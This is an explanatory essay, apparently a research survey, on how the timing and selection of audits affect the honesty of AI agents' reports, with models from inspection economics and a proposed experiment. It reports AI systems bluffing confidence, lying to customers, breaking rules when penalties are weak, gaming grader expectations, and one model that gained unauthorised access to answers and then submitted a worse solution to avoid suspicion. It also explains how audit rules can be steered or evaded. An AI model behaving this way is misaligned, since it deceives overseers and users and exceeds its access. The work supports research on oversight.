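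A company can keep records between tasks even if the agent remembers nothing. Suppose a company will offer an agent 20 more tasks, and the agent gains 1 from each task it gets. It can do only half of them, so an honest agent would turn down the rest and gain 10. A dishonest agent claims it can do every task, and gets them all until a check exposes it and the company stops using it. It gains 5 if the check comes after 5 tasks, and 15 if the check comes after 15. The dishonest agent therefore gains more than the honest one if the check comes after more than 10 tasks, even though the agent values later gains as much as earlier ones and the check is certain to come.

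This works only if the record contains the results of checks. Yang and colleagues point out that if it holds only the agent's own reports, a false claim that passes one review may never be reviewed again.

Training rewards can shape an agent's behaviour even if the agent has no interest in future tasks. Most training frameworks don't discount later rewards, so a check late in the training run counts as much as an early one, but a check made after the developer has calculated the reward has no effect. If an automatic test ends the run and customers find the remaining faults two months later, training never penalises the claims that only customers could have disproved.

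The developer's choice of model has a similar cut-off. A false report counts against a model if the developer discovers it while comparing candidates, but not if the developer discovers it after replacing the model. This favours models whose false reports take a long time to discover, even if no model is trying to delay discovery.

Some models reason about their own training. In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI describes a model that sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. For example, it considered how training might favour one forecast over another. It also sometimes asked OpenAI to exclude its output from training. A model that reasons this way could consider consequences that come after its task has ended.

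### Why honest confidence reports are not an equilibrium

*The Confidence Game*, by Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, models an agent whose future work depends on its record. A user faces a series of tasks and can do each one alone, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to attempt it. Suppose success is worth 10, the effort costs 6 and the fee is 2. The user gains 4 by doing the task alone, so delegating is better only if the agent's chance of success is above 60 percent.

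The agent knows its chance of success, which is high for easy tasks and low for hard ones, and reports either high or low confidence. It collects the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails. The user doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest, and sees how it performs only after delegating.

If the user expects every agent to report honestly, they will take a report of high confidence to mean that the task is easy. If the agent then fails, the user puts it down to bad luck, which could happen to any agent, and learns nothing about this one. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation after failing, so complete honesty can't be an equilibrium.

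Once the user expects some bluffing, a failure can reduce trust. Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds. If the agent's reputation is good enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task in the first round. If one failure would end the user's trust, the agent has to compare the present fee with the next one. Let *w* be the weight it gives to the present fee, 1 − *w* the weight it gives to the next, and *p* its chance of success on a hard task. A bluff gains the present fee and loses the next one with probability 1 − *p*, so the agent bluffs on every hard task if:

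*w* > (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.15, the threshold is *w* = 0.46. An agent that cares slightly more about the next fee than the present one can therefore still bluff every time, because it might succeed by luck.

Below the threshold, the agent bluffs on some hard tasks but not all. If it never bluffed, the user would again attribute every failure to bad luck. The user forgives some failures at random, about half of them at *w* = 0.3. A bluff then gains 0.3 and loses 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.5 on average, also about 0.3, so the agent does equally well by bluffing or telling the truth.

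In this range, making the agent more patient only makes the user forgive more often. It does not reduce how often the agent bluffs. The agent bluffs more when the user trusts it more, because a more trusting user is quicker to blame a failure on bad luck.

An agent may also understate its confidence on an easy task, but only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest. Such a user may take low confidence as a better sign than high confidence.

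### What a language model did in the same game

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it the true chance of success on each task, so ignorance couldn't explain a false report. They tested 25 combinations of the user's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability, each with four weights on the present fee. The model claimed high confidence on 98 percent of easy tasks and on 56 percent of tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

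The model's rate of bluffing hardly changed while the weight on the present was below the threshold. Above it, the rate rose by 12 percentage points in cases where one failure would have ended the user's trust, and by 16 points where it wouldn't have. The theory predicts no rise in the second group, because an agent with a secure reputation should already be bluffing every time.

The model seems to have underestimated the payoff from bluffing. It estimated a 68 percent chance that the user would delegate after a high-confidence report, when the user always would. It also expected less than half of a future fee that was guaranteed. It chose the report that was more profitable by its own estimates 95 percent of the time, so a model with more accurate estimates might have bluffed more.

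In another test, the model answered real multiple-choice maths questions and estimated its chance of being right. It was 9.6 points too confident on average when asked directly, and 19.2 points too confident in the game. If its direct answers show its best estimates and its accuracy stayed the same, about half of the error in the game was sincere overconfidence and half was an honesty gap.

The reports also became less informative. The model's stated confidence was 28.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when it was asked directly, and 13.9 points higher in the game. Of the answers it gave with at least 90 percent confidence, 87 percent were right when it was asked directly and 74 percent were right in the game.

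A bluff looks the same as an honest report of high confidence, so a user can't correct for bluffing by subtracting a fixed amount, as the overseer did earlier with forecasts that were always 10 too high. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the model's reports in the first test at face value would lose 68 percent of the potential gains from delegation. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would still suffer 71 percent of that loss.

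The experiment varies the weight the agent gives to future rewards but keeps the timing of the check fixed, so the user always sees the result before deciding whether to delegate the next task. If the user saw the result only after that decision, a failure in the first round could not cost the agent its second fee, and the weight on that fee would no longer deter bluffing. The experiment therefore shows that a model can respond to the timing of its rewards when they are explicitly described, but not whether it would respond to the timing of an overseer's audits.

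### How training can reward a bluff

Training can teach a model to bluff even if the model never calculates whether bluffing would benefit it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small language models to judge whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. Or it could answer "correct", which tests can't confirm, because they can reveal faults but not prove there are none.

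The reward was *B* for any answer of "correct" and *R* for an answer of "buggy" with a valid example. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *B*, while the honest answer earns *R* only if the example works, which happens with probability *p*. A simple comparison predicts that training favours honesty if:

*pR*/*B* > 1

One of the coding models gave a valid example in 73.5 percent of its attempts, so if *B* = 1, *R* must be above 1.36.

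The comparison leaves out functions that are correct. Rewarding the model for calling these functions correct also makes it more likely to call buggy functions correct. This effect is strongest early in training, so models slightly above the threshold became less honest before they recovered. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven settings, including logic puzzles and maths questions that a model could decline to answer. No run above the threshold ended with the model almost always bluffing.

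Below the threshold, a model can stay honest if it gets better at proving its honest answers before bluffs replace them. At a ratio of 0.95 on the simpler logic puzzles, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. Honesty collapsed in all four comparison runs, in which the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement.

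Rewarding the honest answer too much also causes errors. At a ratio of 3, both coding models called about half of the correct functions buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a ratio above 1 and reducing it once the model has improved. On harder puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67 percent honest at a ratio of 0.92. The same model trained at 0.92 from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent honest, and was at most 47 percent honest after 160 steps.

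The models that ended up bluffing probably still had the information they needed to answer honestly. On the simpler puzzles, a probe fitted before this training could still read the right answer from their internal activity.

The formula depends on whether a check can settle the claim before the developer calculates the reward, not on the date of the check. In the migration, running the tests can quickly settle a claim that 60 modules pass them, but customers may take months to disprove a claim that the modules contain no hidden faults. If training rewards the second claim every time, the agent may learn to bluff about hidden faults while reporting test results honestly.

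Such an agent would seem to respond to how near a check is, but it would only have learned to treat two kinds of claim differently. Telling it that an auditor will look for hidden faults tomorrow might not change its reports. They would improve only after the developer used the auditor's findings in training.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, similarly argues that training can favour agents that treat a safety rule as an obstacle if breaking it brings a higher expected reward than following it, even after penalties from an imperfect monitor. Further training may then make them better at evading the monitor. Separate alignment training may not prevent this, because an agent that can distinguish it from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rule only during alignment training.

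### Models that aim at the grader

A model that infers what its grader rewards might change its reports as soon as it learns of a new audit date, whereas a model reporting out of fixed habit would not. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adjust their behavior to what they believe a grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and company leaders preferred finishing the task.

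Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. This is strong evidence that a model's honesty can depend on what it expects a grader to reward. The documents didn't vary when the grading would happen, though. A model that optimizes only for its grade has no obvious reason to respond to the date unless the date affects the grade.

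The mere possibility of a check can also affect what a model submits. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Not every model trained this way becomes so sensitive to its grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with versions available from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

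The variety of the training may matter. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied reinforcement learning makes reasoning about reward more likely to take over, even if it is very rare at first. The likely reason is that a habit such as always reporting success earns a reward only where the grader misses false reports, while working out what the grader rewards is useful everywhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test whether false reports spread as a habit or as part of a general strategy for earning reward.

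OpenAI has tried to remove the reward for hiding a failure. After giving its answer, the model writes a separate confession about whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a shortcut does not reduce the reward for the answer. In the earlier formula, this lowers the gain from a false statement instead of bringing the penalty closer. The method still depends on a judge that can recognise a false confession during training.

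### The case for habit and error

If false reports come from carelessness or a fixed habit, moving the check won't affect them. Some evidence supports this. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes AI agents that traded with one another and made 137 false claims about payments. The agents could have checked each claim in a banking ledger, which they had read within the previous simulated day in 73 percent of cases. They also made 70 false claims about product transfers, which no tool could directly verify. The agents sent most messages containing factual claims without checking those claims.

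This looks more like carelessness than deliberate deception. But the agents could have run these checks on their own claims, so the results don't show how they would have reacted to an outside audit. An agent that meant to bluff would also have had little reason to consult the ledger.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests agents with a simulated customer who can check their claims. Eighteen models played customer-service agents with a business reason to deny customers something they were owed, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the researchers asked a neutral question to confirm that the model knew what the customer was owed. The customer started with low, medium or high trust, and checked claims more often when trust was low.

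The models lied in 24 to 25 percent of cases at every level of customer trust. Yet among the 11 models that lied most, the customer caught 72 percent of lies when trust was low and only 32 percent when it was high. This is consistent with the models lying out of habit, regardless of the chance of being caught. But they were never told how much the customer trusted them, so they may not have noticed the difference.

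Some models behave differently when they are told about audits and fines. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to choose a supplier for a company. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier, and the cheapest one cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. With no mention of a penalty, ten of the models always followed the rule. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, seven of the twelve followed the rule less often. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 percent, and Gemma 4 31B from 100 to 48 percent. The other five stayed at 100 percent.

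A fixed habit can't explain a drop from 100 to 34 percent. The weak penalty seems to have led the models to weigh costs instead of following a rule. Announcing a distant check might have the same effect on some models by suggesting that accuracy isn't urgent. But Okamoto and colleagues measured purchases, not reports, and changed the likelihood of an audit together with the size of the fine. They did not vary when the audit would happen.

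I think habit and error probably explain many false reports, especially careless ones about finished work, but the results for Gemini, Gemma and the late version of o3 make it unlikely that they explain all false reports. Their share probably differs between models, so an overseer can't assume a checking schedule that works for one model will work for another.

### An experiment that varies only the date

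No published experiment appears to have varied only how soon verification comes and measured the effect on an AI agent's honesty. The closest is *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), which compares groups of agents whose answers to 400 factual questions are verified either immediately or five steps later. Both conditions start from the same initial answers, which makes the comparison fair. But the study tracks how the answers change, not whether agents report what they believe. The delay also leaves agents with less information until the corrections arrive.

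A direct test could use the migration. A researcher runs an agent until its next report is due, saves the exact state of the run and makes several copies. Each copy receives a notice that an auditor will check its next report. The notices differ only in whether the check comes after 1, 5 or 20 further reports. Everything else about the check stays the same:

- It is certain to take place, and its accuracy is the same on every date.
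- The auditor reads the log and files as they were when the agent sent the report, so later repairs can't hide a false claim.
- A false claim has the same consequence, which follows immediately after the check.
- The task continues for more than 20 further reports, so the session doesn't end before the check.

The agent reports how many modules it has finished and how many would pass a hidden set of tests in their current state. The second number is a prediction, but the agent can't blame an error in it on later events, so a distant check gives the agent no extra deniability. A second experiment could add that deniability by asking how many modules will work on the date of the check.

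The researcher should compare only the first report after the notice, because the copies may do different work after that, and their reports would no longer be comparable. The researcher can therefore stop each copy after one message, which reduces the computation needed. The notice must still be true, so the researcher should choose some runs at random to continue and audit, without telling the agent which ones. The researcher should promise a check in the notice only if the run continues, and the chance of continuing should be the same whatever date the notice gives.

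The audit date might change what the agent believes, so the researcher also needs a private estimate for each date, from a separate copy that has received the same notice. Two more copies, one given no notice and one given a notice without a date, would show the effect of merely mentioning an audit. This comparison matters because the early version of o3 broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty.

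The number of reports needed depends on how often they are false and how large a difference the researcher wants to detect. Suppose the rate is *p*₁ with the nearest check and *p*₂ with the most distant one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each date needs about this many independent reports:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

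Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37 percent of the coding agents' reports they sampled, which offers a rough starting point for *p*₁.

| Rate with the nearest check | Rate with the most distant check | Reports needed for each date |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 42% | 1,500 |
| 37% | 47% | 380 |
| 37% | 57% | 95 |

Using copies of the same saved state can reduce these numbers, because the copies face equally difficult work. If only one of the two copies reports falsely in a quarter of the states, about 195 states would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points. The states should come from separate tasks, because states from the same run would resemble one another and provide less information.

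A reasonable plan would use 400 states with five copies of each, one for each of the three dates, one for the undated notice and one for no notice. That makes 2,000 reports per model, plus the private estimates. The margin of error for the difference between the nearest and most distant check would be about 5 to 7 points, so finding no difference would not rule out a small effect.

The agent might recognise the notice as a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between a grader and users as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer. A second version of the experiment could therefore teach the schedule by training three copies of an open model, one with checks that always come 1 report after a claim, one with checks after 5 and one with checks after 20. The researcher would then give each copy all three notices.

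The model is responding to the prospect of a check if its reports change with the notice, and acting from habit if they depend on the training schedule regardless of the notice. If training doesn't discount later rewards and every check affects the reward, the earlier model implies that the three copies will make the same claims about the saved files. Training a fourth copy with checks that come only after the developer has calculated the reward would show whether a model learns to bluff when checks can't affect its reward.

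## When to check during a long task

An overseer with a limited number of checks has to decide when to make them and whether to announce the dates. Economists have studied this problem for firms, banks and schools. Most of their models assume that the party being inspected wants to keep its job or reputation. That may not be true of an AI agent, so only some of their advice applies to one.

### Three schedules for the migration

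Suppose deniability is the only channel, so the honesty gap is 0.8 points for each day until the next check. Suppose also that the agent sends ten daily reports, starting ten days before the final count, and in each one forecasts how many modules will work at the next check.

With a single check on day 10, the average distance is 5.5 days and the average gap is 4.4 points. A second check on day 5 cuts the average distance to 3 days and the average gap to 2.4 points. If the overseer instead checks at random, with a one in five chance each day, the agent always expects to wait five days, so the gap stays at 4 points.

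| Schedule | Checks in ten days | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 only | 1 | 4.4 | 8 |
| Days 5 and 10 | 2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Every second day | 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Every day | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One in five chance each day | 2 on average | 4 | 4 |

The random schedule uses as many checks as the fixed schedule (days 5 and 10), but the average wait between a report and the next check is longer. This is because random checks are unevenly spaced, and most reports fall in the long intervals.

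The 4-point estimate may be too high, though, because it is based on a wait of exactly five days, when the actual wait is uncertain. In the deniability model, the overseer forgives an error according to the time that has actually passed, so a check tomorrow would punish a gap five times as severely as a check in five days. An agent that weighs every possible date would choose a gap of 0.8 divided by the average of 1/*τ*. That average is 0.40 here, so the gap is about 2 points, slightly smaller than with two fixed dates. Which schedule produces the smaller gap depends on whether the agent responds to the average wait or to the risk of an early check.

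The example also leaves out that an agent could tidy up its modules just before a check if it knew the date. US nursing homes receive unannounced inspections at fairly predictable intervals. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that the homes put in less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approaches, and that patient survival follows the same pattern. Air near pollution monitors that ran on a schedule was likewise cleaner only on the days they ran.

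The 0.8 points apply only to forecasts, not to claims about finished work. In the migration, a check on day 5 can't settle a forecast for day 10, so the overseer benefits from the extra check only by also asking for a forecast of the day 5 count.

### Known dates or surprise checks

*Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a model by Ball and Knoepfle in which regular inspections on known dates are best when effort mainly brings success sooner, and random inspections are best when effort mainly prevents a breakdown.

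In the basic version of the model, an agent chooses in secret whether to work or slack, and gains something every day the project continues. Each check reveals any past slacking, and a failed check ends the project. The overseer commits to a schedule of checks in advance and wants the one that keeps the agent working with the fewest resources.

The result comes from how the agent weighs uncertainty about when it will be punished. A punishment matters only if the project is still running when it arrives. Suppose the agent's task is to keep the new system running after the launch, and slacking causes a fatal breakdown with a probability of 10 percent a day. A check on day 5 then catches a slacking agent 59 percent of the time, and the rest of the time the system breaks down first. If the overseer instead tosses a coin to choose between day 1 and day 9, the average date is the same, but the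 average chance of catching the agent rises to 64 percent, from 90 percent on day 1 and 39 percent on day 9. The uncertain date deters more because checking on day 1 raises the chance of catching the agent by more than checking on day 9 lowers it.

Suppose the agent is still building the system. An honest agent has a 10 percent chance of finishing each day, and a slacking agent never finishes. The slacking agent's project will still be running whenever the check comes, so if the agent discounts the future only slightly, an uncertain date deters slacking hardly more than a fixed one. It also raises the expected cost, because the overseer pays to check an honest agent only if the agent hasn't finished by then. That happens 59 percent of the time with a check on day 5 and 64 percent with the coin toss.

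In practice, the coin toss would fail in both cases. Once day 1 had passed without a check, the agent would know it was safe until day 9. The best random schedule therefore has the same chance of a check at every moment.

Whether checks are random or regular can affect their cost a good deal. In one example, slacking forever without checks would be worth twice as much to the agent as working, and discounting counts as part of the chance that the project ends. Random checks then cost 50 percent more than regular ones if working makes the project end twice as fast as slacking does, and 17 percent less if slacking makes it end twice as fast as working does.

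Two changes to the model alter this advice. If a check can miss slacking, the overseer should space checks further apart, because a second check soon after the first is unlikely to give a different result. If the agent can quickly erase the evidence by working hard just before a check, checking at random dates becomes better, even for work that mainly speeds success. Reading old logs can largely close this repair channel.

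The model is about effort, so it applies to false reports only if they benefit the agent until a check exposes them. The agent doesn't have to be impatient, because the chance that the project ends already makes later punishments count for less. But neither schedule deters the agent unless it loses something when the project ends. Training could create such a loss by rewarding each completed step and ending the run after a failed check.

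### Checks that inform as well as deter

An overseer may also want to know how the work is going, for example to decide whether to send help. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a firm whose quality is high or low and changes at random, though effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high, and each inspection makes the true quality public.

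Effort today helps the firm only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. Suppose the weight the firm gives an inspection falls at a rate of 10 percent for each day it lies ahead, partly because the firm is impatient and partly because quality may change before then. Suppose also that the firm makes a full effort only if the next inspection keeps at least 60 percent of its weight on average. Inspections on fixed dates can then be at most 5.1 days apart. Random inspections can be up to 6.7 days apart on average, a rate of 0.15 a day, which requires 23 percent fewer inspections.

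The saving arises because fixed dates motivate the firm unevenly. Just after an inspection, the next one is barely close enough to keep the firm working, and the incentive then grows much stronger than necessary as that date approaches. Random inspections keep the incentive at the required level throughout.

If the overseer mainly wants information, fixed dates are better, because an inspection reveals little right after the previous one and more as the overseer's knowledge of the quality goes out of date. When both purposes matter, the best schedule can be a period without inspections followed by random ones. In the example, the overseer could promise three days without an inspection, inspect on the third day with a probability of 52 percent, and otherwise inspect at a random time after that, at a rate of 0.15 a day. The average interval between inspections would be 6.2 days.

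Only the random part of this schedule depends on the firm's concern for its reputation. Varas and colleagues show that when the overseer doesn't need to motivate anyone, the best inspections come on fixed dates, chosen for what the inspections will reveal. The same schedule therefore applies to an AI agent that does good work regardless of inspections and to one that does not respond to them at all. In both cases, the overseer should check when its uncertainty is large enough to justify an inspection.

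### One review partway through

Cetemen and colleagues ask when to hold a single review during a project of fixed length. The overseer sees only a noisy measure of the agent's effort and can pay only a limited amount for a good result.

To motivate work after the review, the overseer has to offer a prize that a lazy agent could also win by luck. The remaining work is therefore worth something to the agent, and the overseer can use it as a reward for what the agent has already done. The best policy has up to four outcomes. From the worst score to the best, they are:

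- The project ends and the agent gets nothing.
- The agent continues, but has to meet a demanding target to be paid.
- The agent continues with an easier target.
- The agent receives the full reward immediately and does no more work.

A later review gives better evidence of effort but leaves less remaining work for the overseer to offer as a reward. In a numerical example, the best date is 73 percent of the way through the project, which would be about day 7 of the migration. A review then raises the overseer's payoff from 0.195 to 0.239. A very early review lowers the payoff because the score would be mostly luck. When the limit on pay is two and a half times as high, a review on any date lowers the payoff. In that case, the overseer can do better by offering a large prize for a final result that luck alone would rarely produce.

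Keeping the date of a check secret can work better than any fixed date. The overseer can choose randomly between an early date, which leaves more work to offer the agent, and a late one, which gives better evidence.

In the comparison of schedules, checks on days 7 and 10 would give an average gap of 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 for days 5 and 10. An overseer who preferred to judge effort on day 7 would therefore give up little honesty. However, the midterm review in this model only serves to motivate the agent, so there is no reason to hold one if the agent is indifferent to the remaining work. The limit on pay may also not apply to AI agents, since a developer can choose how large a training reward to give.

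### Whether to verify early or late claims of success

In the model by Li and Libgober described earlier, an agent finds projects one after another and wants any one of them accepted, preferably soon. The optimal probability of verification can fall or rise over time, depending on what happens at the deadline.

Suppose each project has a 50 percent chance of being good, and both parties value a payoff in the next round at 80 percent of the same payoff now. A good project is worth 100 to the overseer, a poor one is worth nothing, and verifying a claim costs 50. The overseer's best policy is to accept only projects the agent claims are good in the first three rounds, and to accept any project in round 4. If it catches the agent lying, it accepts nothing from then on.

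An agent with a poor project can admit it and wait for the next round, or lie and hope nobody verifies the claim. If acceptance is worth 1 to the agent, a lie is worth 1 minus the chance of verification. The overseer saves money by setting that chance just high enough to make the two choices equally good for the agent.

In round 3, admitting a poor project is worth 0.8 because the agent is certain of acceptance in the next round, so the overseer has to verify only 20 percent of claims. In round 2, an honest agent has to get through two more rounds, so admitting a poor project is worth only 0.72 and the overseer has to verify 28 percent. The chance of verification falls as the deadline nears because a liar would give up a better prospect.

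The pattern reverses if time is short and accepting a poor project would lose the overseer a lot. For example, if there are only four rounds and a poor project would lose the overseer 300, the overseer would rather end with nothing than accept a poor project in round 4. The agent's prospects therefore get worse over time, and it has less to lose by lying.

| Round | Value of honesty, any project accepted at the deadline | Chance of verification | Value of honesty, only good projects accepted | Chance of verification |
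|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 31% | 0.62 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 28% | 0.56 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

For the migration, the overseer should therefore think about what will happen on day 10. If the new system will launch then in any case, early claims that it is ready need the most verification. If the overseer would rather cancel than launch a faulty system, the last claims need the most verification.

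A patient agent needs much less verification. If a payoff in the next round keeps 99 percent of its value, the overseer in the first example can wait up to 99 rounds and has to verify only about 2 percent of claims in round 1. AI models seem to discount future payoffs only a little, so keeping them honest in this setting would take little verification, provided that they value eventual acceptance.

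If verifying a claim costs more than a good project is worth, the overseer should start by rejecting some claims at random without verifying any, and begin verifying later. The later verification reassures an honest agent that the overseer will accept a good project once the agent finds one, which makes the agent more willing to admit to poor projects in the early rounds.

An agent may doubt the overseer's threat never to accept anything from a liar, because the overseer still needs a project. Li and Libgober therefore consider an overseer who can renegotiate, returning to round 1 after catching a lie instead of giving up. The chance of verification still falls towards the deadline in this case. An overseer who needs the migration finished could likewise send a dishonest agent back to the start of the approval process.

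The threat to the agent in this model is losing its chance of acceptance, which can happen within a single task. A training run could create the same incentive by rewarding acceptance, with slightly less reward for later acceptance and none after a detected lie. If an agent has no stake in acceptance, the overseer has no reason to vary verification in this way.

### Agents that do not fear losing future work

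In some models, a penalty on the current task is enough to deter cheating. In Fallah and Jordan's *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), an agent that skips a safety step loses its pay for the job if an inspection reveals this or if visible harm results. Suppose the pay is 10, the step costs the agent 2, and skipping it causes visible harm 5 percent of the time. The overseer must then inspect at least 16 percent of jobs. If the pay doubles to 20, inspecting about 5 percent is enough, because the agent has more to lose. The model covers a single period and leaves out the timing of inspections, but a reward for one training run could work the same way.

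Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) consider the timing of checks in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*. They study a large population of agents, each of which rarely gets an opportunity to break a rule and considers only the chance of a check at that moment. Their setting resembles that of an overseer with many short AI sessions. The overseer can't commit to a schedule, and the level of risk changes without its knowledge.

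An overseer who checks only when past detections suggest that the risk is high does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data. Once they stop checking, they get no new detections and don't notice when the risk returns. An overseer who also values what checks reveal about the risk keeps checking even when they are less suspicious. Agents expect this and break the rules less often. The benefit disappears if the agents can see the same detection data, which is a reason to keep the history of checks hidden from AI agents.

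Another approach is to give the agent a stake. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes software that adds a short statement of the agent's pay, tenure and role to the text the agent reads, and that chooses at random which claims to audit. Even an audit on a known date can expose an old false claim if the auditor reads the original log, so the paper goes too far in treating a predictable audit as equivalent to no audit when the agent is gaming the system. It is uncertain whether describing a model's tenure in a prompt would make it more honest, although the model in *The Confidence Game* did respond to stated weights on future fees.

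Even an agent whose behavior is unaffected by checks makes mistakes, which is reason enough to check before the end. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive the best interval between checks for an agent that must redo everything since the last successful check whenever it fails one. The interval is roughly the square root of the ratio of the work a check takes to the error rate per step.

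Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of an error, and a check takes as much work as four steps. The formula gives an interval of 20 steps. With checks at that interval, the task takes the equivalent of 147 steps on average, including repeated work. With a single check at the end, it takes 284, because the agent gets through all 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. If the error rate were four times as high, the checks should be twice as frequent. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, Zhao and colleagues correctly forecast the best interval for every amount of work per check that they tried.

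Checks during a task also help the overseer find where the task went wrong. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that the earlier a step is, the less information the final result contains about it. In an example with 50 manufacturing stages, each stage preserves at most 85 percent of the signal about earlier quality. Results from 10,000 finished items are then enough to judge only the last 47 or so stages, so the factory needs at least one check along the way. At 90 percent, the same results would be enough to judge 72 stages, so final testing is sufficient. Evenly spaced checks are best if every stage weakens the signal equally. Otherwise, checks should be closer together where the signal fades fastest.

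These two results rely on error rates or signal losses that an overseer may not know at the start of a task. *Cadence* (2026), a system that supervises coding agents, adjusts the interval between inspections during the task. It lengthens the interval by a fixed number of steps, up to a maximum, after each inspection that calls for only light guidance, and returns to the original interval when it finds serious misbehaviour. This makes sense if problems come from confusion or error, because good behaviour is then evidence of a low error rate. But if an agent behaves well to gain trust, like the enemy in Sobel's model, the rule would leave the longest unchecked stretch just when the agent was ready to exploit it.

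## How reports should decide what is checked

An overseer who can't inspect everything may use the agent's reports to choose what to inspect. For example, if the agent mentions trouble with the payment module, the overseer inspects that module. But the agent can then steer the checks by choosing what to mention.

### Why checking what the agent mentions leads to omission

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a language model questions with separate parts, such as the paragraphs of a text or the numbers in a maths problem. The model answers, then rates from 0 to 1 how much each part influenced its answer. To check a rating, a verifier changes that part three times and records how often the answer changes. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its rating and the fraction of changes that altered the answer.

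Suppose changing a paragraph alters the answer half the time, so the honest rating is 0.5. Three tries can't give exactly half, so when the verifier checks the paragraph, the honest rating still loses 0.083 on average, while a rating of zero loses 0.333. If the verifier picks paragraphs without regard to their ratings, the honest rating loses less on average. But if it picks them in proportion to their ratings, it never checks a paragraph rated zero, so a model can avoid any loss by rating every paragraph zero.

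The temptation comes from noise in the checks. If the checks were exact, an agent would lose nothing by giving an honest rating. In the migration, tests that sometimes fail at random would create the same temptation, because an agent that draws attention to a module risks an undeserved failure.

Rewarding the model for every checked part that it rates above zero causes the opposite problem. If the bonus is *B* and the verifier checks a part that had no influence but was rated *p*, the model scores *B* − *p*². Any rating between zero and √*B* then scores higher than a rating of zero, so the model claims influences that don't exist.

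Zhang and colleagues computed the most profitable ratings for a simulated agent in 4,000 recorded cases:

| Audit rule | Honest ratings | Real influences rated zero | Inflated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| In proportion, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independent of the ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 63.1 percent of honest ratings in the top row overstates the agent's honesty. It matches the share that the agent inflated under the bonus, which suggests that the parts rated honestly had no influence, so zero was the honest rating. The agent apparently hid nearly every influence that existed.

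The remedy is to check every part at some minimum rate, or floor, whatever its rating. When the verifier spread 10 percent of its checks evenly over all parts and assigned the rest by rating, about 98 percent of the simulated agent's ratings were honest. The total number of checks stayed the same.

Ten percent won't always be enough. If all parts have the same influence *Δ* and the verifier tries each one *n* times, honest ratings beat a report of all zeros when the floor's share of the checks exceeds:

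(1 − *Δ*)/(1 − *Δ* + *nΔ*)

With three tries, this is 4 percent for an influence of 0.9 but 25 percent for an influence of 0.5. With ten tries, the second figure falls to 9 percent. Noisier checks therefore need a larger floor.

Five real models, three Qwen and two DeepSeek, then chose from a menu of reports that included an honest one and one with all zeros. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, they almost always chose all zeros under proportional auditing and the honest report under independent auditing. But their instructions were to pick the highest reward shown, so this tested little more than whether they could read a table. When the models had only a description of the audit rule, they chose the honest report much less often.

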